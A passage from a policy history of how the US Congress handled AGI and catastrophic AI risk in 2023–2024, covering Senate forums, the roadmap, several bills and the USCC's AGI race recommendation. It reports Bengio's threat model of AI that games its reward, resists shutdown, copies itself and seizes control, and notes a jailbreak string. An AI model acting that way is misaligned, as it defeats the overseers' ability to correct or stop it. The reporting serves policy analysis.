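Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both testified at the July hearing, returned with more specific proposals. Bengio (2023) defined AGI in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* as generalist, autonomous systems that match or surpass people in most or all knowledge work, and estimated that it was a few years to a few decades away.

Bengio described three ways a system could end up with harmful goals. First, someone might deliberately tell it to put its own survival first. Second, developers might try to build in safety constraints and fail. He pointed out that researchers had already found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question, including how to build weapons. Third, developers reward good behavior during training, but they can't check what goal the system has learned as a result. It might come to value the reward for its own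 sake and take control from its operators to keep receiving it.

In each case the system would have a reason to avoid being switched off, perhaps by copying itself to other computers. Bengio acknowledged that anyone can be only so confident about dangers that nobody has reproduced in a laboratory, but he still considered catastrophe a distinct possibility.

His main proposal was to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that a potentially catastrophic system was safe before fully training it. A regulator would hold an off-switch. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, also wanted developers to prove safety, but only before release. That could be too late to prevent loss of control, because a system that can break out of its developer's computers could do so before anyone releases it.

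Because "safe" is too vague to enforce, Russell listed some behaviors that developers should have to rule out: an AI system copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information, and defaming real people. The defamation rule would have covered products already on the market, since Russell said chatbots were already defaming people.

The strongest warning came from Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the technical problems of making smarter-than-human AI safe. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that developers grow modern AI systems more than they design them, and that nobody can read a system's goals from the trillions of numbers inside it. MIRI judged that if developers built smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, the most likely outcome would be human extinction. Bourgon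 supported this judgment with analogies, such as the species that humans have driven extinct without hostility, and with the lack of progress on alignment, but he offered no calculation.

He wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would refuse to build such systems until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. Members would enforce this by controlling hardware, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialized chips. They would register advanced chips, deny them to countries outside the coalition, and keep the most powerful hardware in a limited number of monitored data centers, with no exceptions for any government or military. The senators also discussed that afternoon how to increase the US military's use of AI.

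### Those who thought the fear overblown

In a headline in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund, described AI as a general-purpose technology with many beneficial uses and "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe."

Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, made a more detailed case in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (2023). She objected to the phrase "God-like AI," which an investor had popularized that spring. She compared the alarm with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Europe, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. No black hole formed, and stopping the research would have been a mistake.

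One weakness of the comparison is that physicists could check the black-hole fear against a well-tested theory, while Bengio, Russell and Bourgon all said that nobody understands how the AI systems work inside. Omaar's conclusion was more cautious than her analogy. She thought policymakers would have to contend with the risk because some experts warned about AGI, others dismissed it, and policymakers couldn't know who was right. She proposed an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to agree on a definition of AGI, build tests for it, watch for its arrival and plan a response.

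Several other participants wanted to keep the focus on existing harms. According to the senators' later summary, they argued that work on short-term problems would build the infrastructure for handling long-term ones. Someone could hold this view about priorities and still take AGI very seriously.

### What the senators said afterwards

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) offered four points on which he thought everyone could agree. One was that alignment research is key to reducing existential risk, and that the federal government should help make sure it happened quickly. This was an unusual statement for a majority leader, and it is probably the strongest endorsement to come out of the forums for those worried about existential risk.

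Another of the four points is hard to reconcile with the statements. Schumer said that competition in the open-source community could be a powerful tool for safety if leading developers took a more open approach. Bengio had written that openly releasing the most capable systems could lead to catastrophe, and Russell had written that open models dramatically increased every risk on his list. They may have softened their positions in the room, but outsiders can't tell without a transcript.

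The same problem affects Schumer's remark to reporters that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* also reports a calmer tone, but describes a clear divide over how much of a threat AGI posed and whether it would arrive soon. Young wanted to stop sorting risks into "doomsday" and "not doomsday" and find a vocabulary and a method for measuring the levels in between.

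Rounds said the group was considering "five or six" bills but would not name them. The afternoon's forum on national security ended with much more agreement. Schumer afterward called for robust investment in defense AI, and Alex Karp, chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, told Axios that the technology should get 1% of the Pentagon's budget.

### AGI in the Senate roadmap

On May 15, 2024, the four senators released their 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, 2024). In it they gave the eighth forum a milder name, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks," and used the same title for a policy section. That section does not mention AGI, which the roadmap discusses only in its last policy section, on national security. The abbreviation "AGI" occurs six times in the document, the full phrase once, and "superintelligence"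 never.

In the first passage, the senators note that US intelligence agencies monitor AI developed by adversaries, "including artificial general intelligence," and encourage committees to consider legislation to strengthen that work.

In the second passage, the senators acknowledge great uncertainty about whether general-purpose AI will reach AGI, and a lack of agreement on what AGI is or what threshold would count as reaching it. They ask "the relevant committees" to define AGI better in consultation with experts, estimate how likely its development is and how large the risks would be, and develop a policy framework based on that analysis.

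The request is only slightly longer than the next item, which is about using AI to manage space debris. It makes sense to define AGI before estimating its likelihood, because a committee that used OpenAI's definition would be estimating the likelihood of something different from a committee that used Russell's stricter one. The request is closer to Omaar's proposal than to what Bengio, Russell or Bourgon wanted, since it starts with finding out what AGI is and leaves rules for later.

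| Subject | Where it stands | Approximate length | What the senators ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation and spending | First policy section | More than 1,000 words | At least $32 billion a year outside defense, plus a long list of programs |
| Jobs | Second policy section | More than 400 words | Retraining bills, data on automation, plans for displaced workers |
| Children | Two items under "High Impact Uses of AI" | 100 words | Bills on AI-generated sexual abuse material and on online harms |
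| AGI | Two items under "National Security" | 130 words | Better monitoring of rivals; a definition, an estimate and a framework |

The senators gave slightly more space in the roadmap to AGI than to children. They named harms that were already happening to children and suggested legislation against those harms, but they mostly asked other senators to study AGI.

The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier advisory body, which had recommended $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. The four senators wanted to reach the full amount as soon as possible, partly through emergency funding. An online critique, *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, objected that they had borrowed the total and attached a wish list without estimating the cost of each item. The roadmap could not fund anything by itself.

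Parts of the roadmap would affect AGI without naming it. In the section on jobs, the senators foresee "increasingly capable general purpose AI systems" that could displace workers, and ask for a policy framework to address this. In the section on risks, they ask committees to consider rules based on what a system can do and to specify when a developer must have a model evaluated before release. Such rules would probably cover an AGI developer, as Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing proposal would have. The senators also suggest determining when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear secrets.

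### What became of the request

No Senate committee appears to have published the definition, estimates and framework that the roadmap called for. The working group had no power to give orders, and it named no committee, set no deadline and offered no money for the work. Because the roadmap referred only to "relevant" committees, several could reasonably have assumed that the work belonged to another.

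In the months that followed, Blumenthal and Hawley's September 2024 hearing came closest to what the roadmap had asked for. Two expert witnesses, Helen Toner and William Saunders, gave their subcommittee a definition of AGI and a range of dates for its arrival, but the senators did not use the testimony to make their own estimate. Congress later directed a Pentagon committee to study AGI in the defense act for fiscal 2026.

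### Did the forums delay legislation?

Reactions to the roadmap were mostly negative, as the title of *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) suggests. *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, found few calls for explicit guardrails. The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* similarly described the document as light on specific regulation. Business groups were happier, and Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations and noted that many matched what the Chamber had long wanted.

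Max Tegmark, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, had taken part in the forum on innovation. The institute's *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* pointed to new models that OpenAI and Google had released that same week and complained that the companies were meanwhile locked in an accelerating race without meaningful oversight.

The dates are fairly good evidence that the process delayed legislation. Blumenthal and Hawley had a framework for a law in September 2023, the month of the first forum. In December, Schumer wanted committees to begin writing and introducing bills in early 2024. The roadmap came out in mid-May, when the 118th Congress had less than eight months left and an election ahead, and much of it consisted of recommendations that committees "consider" or "explore" a subject. Bengio had warned the senators that safeguards would take time to develop and that AGI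 might come soon, so the delay mattered to anyone who shared his view.

Schumer replied, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, that Congress had faced a choice between watching from the sidelines and making a new kind of bipartisan effort. The working group also pointed out that AI doesn't fit within any single committee's jurisdiction, and described its own work as a complement to the committees' work. Rounds argued that committees would be less willing to accept the ideas if the four senators claimed ownership of them early.

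Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, praised the forums' discussions as productive, though Schumer himself called a comprehensive bipartisan law "exceedingly ambitious."

It's hard to show that the forums stopped any particular bill. Committees remained free to act throughout, and a strict AI law would still have needed 60 votes in the Senate. But as majority leader, Schumer had the most influence over what reached the floor, and a committee chair who knew Schumer was preparing a plan had good reason to wait for it.

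### The House task force

The House started later, in February 2024, when Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed 12 members to a task force on AI (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024). Two Californians led it, Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. The task force was to explore how Congress could keep the United States in the lead on AI while considering guardrails against "current and emerging threats."

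The House task force published its report on December 17, 2024. It is far longer than the Senate roadmap, with 253 pages, 66 key findings and 89 recommendations, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). None of its 15 chapters is about AGI, while agriculture, small business and energy use each get one. Among the fifteen reactions that Iyer and Hendrix collected, one respondent described the report as rejecting "AI doom" scenarios. The choice of chapters fits that interpretation. The task force organized its work around industries and existing areas of law, and a system that can do almost any job, or that escapes its operators' control, doesn't belong to any one of them.

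The task force members left export controls, election integrity, law enforcement and transportation, among other subjects, for later study, according to Elkind of Fox News, and they thought it unreasonable to expect immediate action from Congress. The 118th Congress ended less than three weeks after the report's release, so any bill based on their recommendations had to start in the next Congress, where a fight over state AI laws soon took up much of the attention.

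## The bipartisan bills on extreme AI risks, 2023 and 2024

Two days after the House task force released its report, five senators introduced a bill that would have let the Commerce Department block the release of an AI model. It would also have set prison terms for anyone who knowingly released a blocked model. The bill grew out of a framework that four of the senators had published in April 2024, a month before the Senate roadmap. Other members had introduced narrower bills on AI in nuclear launch decisions, on AI and biological weapons, and on the government's new institute for testing AI. Each of these bills had sponsors from both parties, counting both chambers.

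### The April 2024 framework

On April 16, 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine) wrote to Schumer and the other three senators who had run the AI forums. In their letter (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024), they acknowledged worries about disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs, and argued that any comprehensive law should also guard against catastrophes involving biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons.

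The senators relied mostly on warnings from government agencies and on early experiments. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory had testified in September 2023 that a small group with powerful enough AI tools could secretly develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. Another researcher had got a chatbot to explain how to build a dirty bomb. The senators cited one statement from Schumer's forum on "doomsday scenarios", by Rocco Casagrande of the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, as evidence about bioweapons. They did not cite Bengio, Russell or Bourgon, who had warned the same forum about AI escaping human control.

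The framework would apply only to models that met two conditions. They had to be trained using more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), the threshold President Biden had used in an executive order the previous October. They also had to be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing power for AI would have to report big purchases and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. A developer would have to notify the overseer before training a covered model, build in safeguards against the four dangers, and protect the model from theft and leaks. Before release, the developer would have to have the model evaluated and get a license. Licenses could come in tiers, so that a low-risk model might qualify for open-source release, which lets anyone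 download and modify it, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

The senators suggested four possible overseers without choosing one. The first was a new interagency body like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The others were the Commerce Department, a new agency, and the Energy Department, which has long experience with nuclear secrets.

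### What the December bill would have done

By December the senators had chosen the Commerce Department. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined them, and on December 19, 2024, they introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* as S. 5616.

The bill kept the framework's two conditions, in slightly different words, and added a third, that users in the United States must have access to the model. It is unclear how this applies to a model still in training, which nobody has access to yet, because the bill counts anyone who starts to train a covered model as its developer. The Commerce Department or a court would have had to resolve this.

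Owners of data centers capable of 10^20 operations per second, with fast enough connections between machines, would have to report who they were and where the centers were. At full theoretical speed, such a center could reach the 10^26-operation threshold in under twelve days, though real training runs are slower. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing providers would have to collect information on their foreign customers, including their ultimate owners and where they would use the product.

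A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office would oversee all this. Its head would be an under secretary with national security experience, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency, would each lend the office at least one employee, and it could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. The bill authorized $50 million for the office, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

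Within a year, the office would write standards for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its flaws. Developers would have to follow these standards during training. They would also have to follow separate cybersecurity standards to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model.

The office would also design an evaluation, which the developer would run, sending in the results before releasing the model. The evaluation would compare how well a person could create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat with the model and without it. The under secretary could then open a review, which would have to end within 90 days, and could prohibit the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce those risks. The developer would get an explanation and could ask for another review or appeal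 to the Secretary of Commerce.

This was a considerably weaker check than the license in the framework. A licensing system keeps a model off the market until the government approves it. The bill did not require the under secretary to review every model, and a release would be illegal only if it were prohibited. Nor did the bill expressly require developers to wait for a review to finish, although the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. The senators also dropped the notice before training and the tiers of release.

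Failing to comply with any part of the law could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day, and anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* called the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. But when the bill was introduced, the 118th Congress had only fifteen days left. Romney, who had not run for reelection, was leaving the Senate, while the other four sponsors kept their seats. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), an entry in a science policy tracker, lists the introduction as the only action on the bill. The sponsors must have known that it could not pass before the session ended, so they probably meant it as a draft for others to take up.

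### Objections and the sponsors' answers

A compute threshold is easy to apply but is only a rough guide to danger, and, as Altman had told the Senate in 2023, Congress would have to revise it. The sponsors proposed that the Commerce Department recommend changes at least every two years, based on models' ability to help with weapons, but Congress would have to pass a law each time to adopt them.

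The threshold of 10^26 operations also applied to specialized models, so a company could design a model for biology and stay outside the bill by training it with fewer operations. Biden's executive order had set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The senators cited the order but did not adopt that lower threshold.

Another objection is that chatbots repeat what is already on the internet. The senators conceded in their letter that a dedicated person could find much of the information online, but they were worried about a single tool that gathers it and explains it to people without training. The bill's baseline is a good answer because the office would have to measure what a model adds to what people can already do.

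Marcus had warned in 2023 that licensing could burden small companies most. The sponsors replied that their rules would apply only to the largest and most advanced models and must not shut out new entrants. But the bill's line about new entrants is a sense of Congress, which has no legal force. The bill also defines a developer to include anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, or trains it further for a particular purpose. A startup that adapted a very large open model might therefore have had to meet the same standards as the company that built it.

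The 90-day deadlines were meant to limit delay, but a first review, a second review and an appeal could each take 90 days. That adds up to about nine months, and a model might be out of date by then.

The bill's requirements would have been hardest to meet for developers of open models. The office would have judged whether a developer had built in enough safeguards, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to train the safeguards away, and the developer can't recall the copies. The framework addressed this problem with tiered licenses. The bill had no tiers, and it gave the under secretary explicit power to prohibit a release but no explicit power to limit who could have the model.

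### Nuclear launch

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* with Senators Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. Its House supporters were Democrats Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck. The bill proposed to forbid using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or choose targets for one, with an autonomous weapons system that was not under "meaningful human control". A person would have to control the choice of targets and the time, place and manner of use.

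This was already Pentagon policy. The sponsors quoted the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. A president can change that policy without Congress, so putting it in law would have made it harder to undo.

The Senate bill went to the Armed Services Committee on May 1, 2023. ProPublica's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) lists that referral as the bill's latest major action. Lieu also tried to amend the defense bill. His one-sentence *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023), offered in the House of Representatives that July, directed the Secretary of Defense to require meaningful human control over any nuclear launch.

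Congress enacted a softer version, with no funding ban or penalty, in the NDAA for fiscal 2025. The text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, described it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command, but that description overlooks the Pentagon's 2022 promise.

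In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee revived the idea of a ban in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the draft would categorically prohibit using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but that its rules on military AI faced an uncertain path through Congress.

### Biosecurity

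Markey and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) in the Senate that July. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, sponsored it in the House, according to Akin's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023).

One bill would have required an assistant secretary in the health department to assess whether people could use AI, "intentionally or unintentionally", to develop new pathogens, bioweapons or chemical weapons, and then to act on the findings. The sponsors mentioned open-source models in particular. A companion bill would have had the department write a strategy for responding to such threats.

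Neither bill put any duty on AI companies. The risk assessment bill went to the Senate health committee on July 19, 2023, and ProPublica's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) lists no major action after that.

### The AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration had set up the AI Safety Institute as a small office inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). No law had created it, so a later administration could close it or change its duties. Two bills would have given it a legal basis.

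Senators Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young led the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, S. 4178. The leaders of the House task force, Obernolte and Lieu, introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* with the senior Republican and Democrat on the Science Committee. The House version would have renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

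The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) compares the two bills. Under the Senate bill, the government would also run a program to test AI systems for "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities" and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, with AI companies taking part voluntarily. The House bill would give its body a broader but vaguer mission, $10 million for the first year and an end date after six years. The Future of Life Institute thought relying on voluntary cooperation would probably limit both bodies, and that even the 30 specialist hires in the Senate version were far too few.

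To reassure companies, the House sponsors gave the center no new enforcement powers and no authority to make a company hand over data. They also barred government agencies from using what a company shared to regulate that company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

These bills got further than S. 5616. The House committee approved its version on September 11, 2024, two days after its introduction. The Senate committee approved S. 4178 by voice vote, as MeriTalk reported, but did not formally send it to the full Senate until December 18. Neither bill reached a floor vote. K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) notes that people expected the defense act to be the last chance for AI bills in that Congress, and that negotiators left many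 of those bills out of it. Senators introduced a successor, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, in February 2026.

### Did Congress prefer misuse to autonomous AI?

S. 5616, the framework behind it, the two 2023 bills and the House institute bill don't mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's comparison doesn't list any of the three among the tests in the Senate institute bill either. The table gives the closest wording in each bill.

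| Bill | Main duty | Furthest stage | Closest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch (2023) | No federal money for launches without human control | Referred to committee; softer policy enacted in the fiscal 2025 NDAA | "Meaningful human control" |
| Biosecurity (2023) | Health officials assess AI's role in biological and chemical threats | Referred to committee | AI used "unintentionally" |
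| Senate institute bill (2024) | NIST institute and voluntary testing | Approved by committee | "Autonomous offensive cyber capabilities" |
| House institute bill (2024) | NIST center and voluntary standards | Approved by committee | "Unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" |
| S. 5616 (2024) | Evaluation before release, with power to prohibit it | Introduced | Studies of "unforeseen challenges and new risks" |

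Congress may have preferred to legislate against people who misuse AI and leave AI that acts on its own for later. S. 5616 is the best evidence for this, because its sponsors had a clear chance to include both. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (May 2024), MIRI praised the senators for addressing extreme risks directly, but asked them to also cover the difficulty of controlling increasingly autonomous systems. MIRI argued that these systems could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people.

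Seven months later, the senators had added radiological weapons to their list, but not loss of control. They also barred the office from requiring evaluations for any danger outside the list. But Romney said in Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) that he wanted restrictions on actions that could have "existential, or health, or other serious consequences."

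The senators probably had practical reasons for focusing on weapons. The Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies had already warned about misuse, and the Energy Department employs nuclear weapons experts. Officials can test for misuse by comparing what a would-be attacker can do with and without a chatbot. Loss of control was harder to test for because, as Bengio had acknowledged, nobody had reproduced it in a laboratory. A short list of dangers also made it easier to tell companies that the office wouldn't expand its demands.

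Some of the bill's supporters thought it covered more. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described it as a safeguard against both "misuse and misalignment". This has some merit, since a cyber evaluation might reveal that a model can break into computers, whether or not a person directs it. But the bill's baseline is what a person can do without the model, and a developer would need the evaluation only before giving outsiders access, so a company could have used a dangerous model internally indefinitely without one. Loss of control could start during that internal use, and the biennial studies of new risks would at best have led to a report about it.

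The nuclear launch bill doesn't fit the claim about misuse, because its sponsors wanted to stop the military from handing the launch decision to a machine. It seems to be the only one of these proposals to have become law in any form. A fairly simple program could launch a missile if someone connected it to one, so the bill isn't about AGI. But it shows that members of both parties would support a rule about machines acting without human control when the danger was concrete and the rule applied to the government.

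The views of five senators whose bill never had a hearing or a vote also can't be attributed to Congress as a whole. The committees that did vote approved institutes with broad missions and no power over companies, which is little evidence of whether they feared misuse more than autonomous AI. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the senators who came closest to binding rules on frontier models in 2024 limited those rules to weapons. Blumenthal and Hawley had set no such limit in their 2023 framework, and in 2025 they named loss of control in S. 2938.

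## The 2024 US-China commission report and its call for an AGI program

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body, urged Congress to fund a race to AGI. It listed this first among its recommendations for the year. That May, Schumer's group had mostly asked Senate committees to study AGI. A month after the USCC made its recommendation, Romney and his colleagues introduced their bill to let the Commerce Department block dangerous models.

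### An advisory body

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000, through that year's defense authorization act, to report on how trade and economic relations with China affect national security. The Speaker of the House, the House minority leader and the Senate's majority and minority leaders each appoint three of its 12 members to two-year terms. Commissioners hold hearings and receive classified briefings, but they can't introduce bills, fund programs or give orders to agencies. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 nonbinding recommendations "for congressional consideration".

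The headline of The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* credits Congress with the idea, but the article correctly attributes it to a commission.

All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report and agreed on its ten most important recommendations. The support was bipartisan, since each party's leaders had chosen half of the members. But the report was almost 800 pages long and covered subjects from duty-free parcels to Taiwan, so the vote doesn't show how strongly any one commissioner felt about AGI.

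### The recommendation

The commission recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire an AGI capability. Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with corresponding funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the Secretary of Defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the government's system for defense orders.

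Multiyear authority matters because Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time. A company deciding whether to build a data center for a government customer would want to know that the customer could still pay in the third or fourth year.

The DX rating would give the AGI project's orders priority for scarce equipment. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can rate an order DO or DX. A supplier must generally accept a rated order, fill it before unrated ones, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. DX orders also take priority over the more common DO orders, and the Pentagon reserves the DX rating for a few programs. If a contractor on the AGI project placed a DX order for 50,000 chips, the chip company would have to fill it before an unrated order for the same chips from a bank or a rival AI developer.

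The rating doesn't provide funding or increase the supply of chips. In its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission noted that American companies such as Nvidia dominate the design of advanced chips, but that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. An American priority rating doesn't legally bind a factory in Taiwan. The term "AI ecosystem" is also vague and could include servers, transformers and cooling equipment as well as chips. If most orders had the top rating, the rating wouldn't help a supplier decide which to fill first.

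The commission worded its AGI recommendation unusually firmly. It asked Congress to "establish and fund" the program, but only to "consider legislation" on Chinese involvement in biotechnology and on imports of Chinese robots. It did not propose a budget, a deadline or a lead agency for the AGI program, or attach safety conditions such as the evaluations before release that Romney's group wanted.

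### A definition with two finish lines

The commission's definition of AGI sets two conditions. A system must at least equal people in every area of thinking, and it must also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." A system that only equaled people in every domain would meet the first condition but not the second, which is close to what most people call superintelligence.

A contract to build AGI would have to specify whether the system must match skilled people or surpass the best ones, because the contractor would be paid for delivering it. A company whose system matched a good accountant at accounting and a good chemist at chemistry would say it had delivered AGI. The government could answer that the system hadn't yet surpassed the best accountant or the best chemist.

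### What the commission found about China

The technology chapter contains most of the commission's evidence on AI. It is detailed, but the term AGI appears only in the recommendation. The rest covers chips, data centers, chatbots and military uses. The commission thought the United States was ahead in most of what AI depends on.

| Area | Who led in 2024 | Some of the commission's evidence |
|---|---|---|
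| Advanced chips | The United States and its partners | One estimate put Chinese makers about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips |
| Computing power | The United States | China aimed to go from 197 to 300 quintillion operations per second between 2023 and 2025 |
| AI models | The United States | Estimates of China's lag ranged from at least one year to at least two, though some analysts rated two Chinese models close to GPT-4 by June 2024 |
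| Data | Neither overall | China had more data from surveillance; American data were better in quality and more diverse |
| Elite researchers | The United States | 57% of the top 2% worked there in 2022 and 12% in China, compared with 65% and under 3% in 2019 |

The commission described the United States and China as "neck-and-neck" in critical technologies in general, including batteries, where China was far ahead. In AI specifically, it found that China was having "mixed success". It thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale in high-end AI chips on its own with current technology.

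The evidence the commission cited about China's aims showed an interest in AI, but not necessarily in AGI. It included a 2017 government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, an initiative called "AI+" to spread AI through the economy, and heavy state spending on chips and data centers. The commission also described the Chinese military's interest in AI. Of almost 2,000 military contracts from April to November 2020, 119 appeared to be directly related to AI, and more than half of those were for autonomous vehicles or for intelligence and surveillance.

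Some of the evidence suggests that AGI was not China's priority. Chinese regulators required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their chatbots gave "safe" answers. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a chatbot would refuse to answer, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The commission thought that such rules might hold Chinese AI back. It added that the party's tight grip on the armed forces might make Chinese leaders reluctant to rely on AI for military decisions. The commission did not discuss whether leaders this protective of their control might be wary of a machine smarter than they are, or might badly want one to strengthen that control.

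### What the hearings covered

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held six hearings with 59 expert witnesses for its 2024 report. The report's technology chapter drew on the February 1 hearing, which covered emerging technologies. The hearing transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists panels on Chinese information technology in the United States, on commercial uses of new technologies, and on military modernization, the last titled "China's Race to Transform its Military Through AI and Quantum."

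Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who co-chaired the hearing, called AI "a factory for intelligence" that could "solve any puzzle." He argued that "parity means the West is losing" because China has four times as many people as the United States, so if it matched American productivity, it could have four times the economy and maybe four times the military. This argument is a reason for the United States to want AGI first regardless of what China is doing, but it isn't evidence that China is trying to build AGI.

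*Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, written testimony from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covered investment trends, the main institutions behind China's commercial AI, and China's rules for AI. In the technology chapter, the commission quoted witnesses on research spending, online propaganda, quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries, but none on AGI.

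So the recommendation probably didn't originate at the hearing. Michael Kuiken, who later said he had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, was not yet listed as a member in the February transcript. The commission supported other recommendations in the same chapter at much greater length. For instance, it wanted limits on imports of Chinese humanoid robots and grid batteries, and wrote several pages about each.

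### Lovely's criticism

When the report came out, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." He was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. The same day, Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist writing a book on the race to build superintelligence, found no evidence in the report for Helberg's claim. He counted only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

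Lovely read China's 2017 plan as ordinary industrial policy. Its 2030 target was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $190 billion by his conversion, and one forecast already put China's AI market at $155 billion by then. A government that expected to have AGI by 2030 would presumably have aimed higher. He also cited a July 2024 party document, which an expert on Chinese AI policy considered the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. He warned that governments have an incentive to exaggerate their willingness to cooperate.

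Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These errors suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the draft, though they aren't evidence of what China is doing. Lovely made a mistake too, giving the number of endnotes in the whole report as 344 when the technology chapter alone has more than 600.

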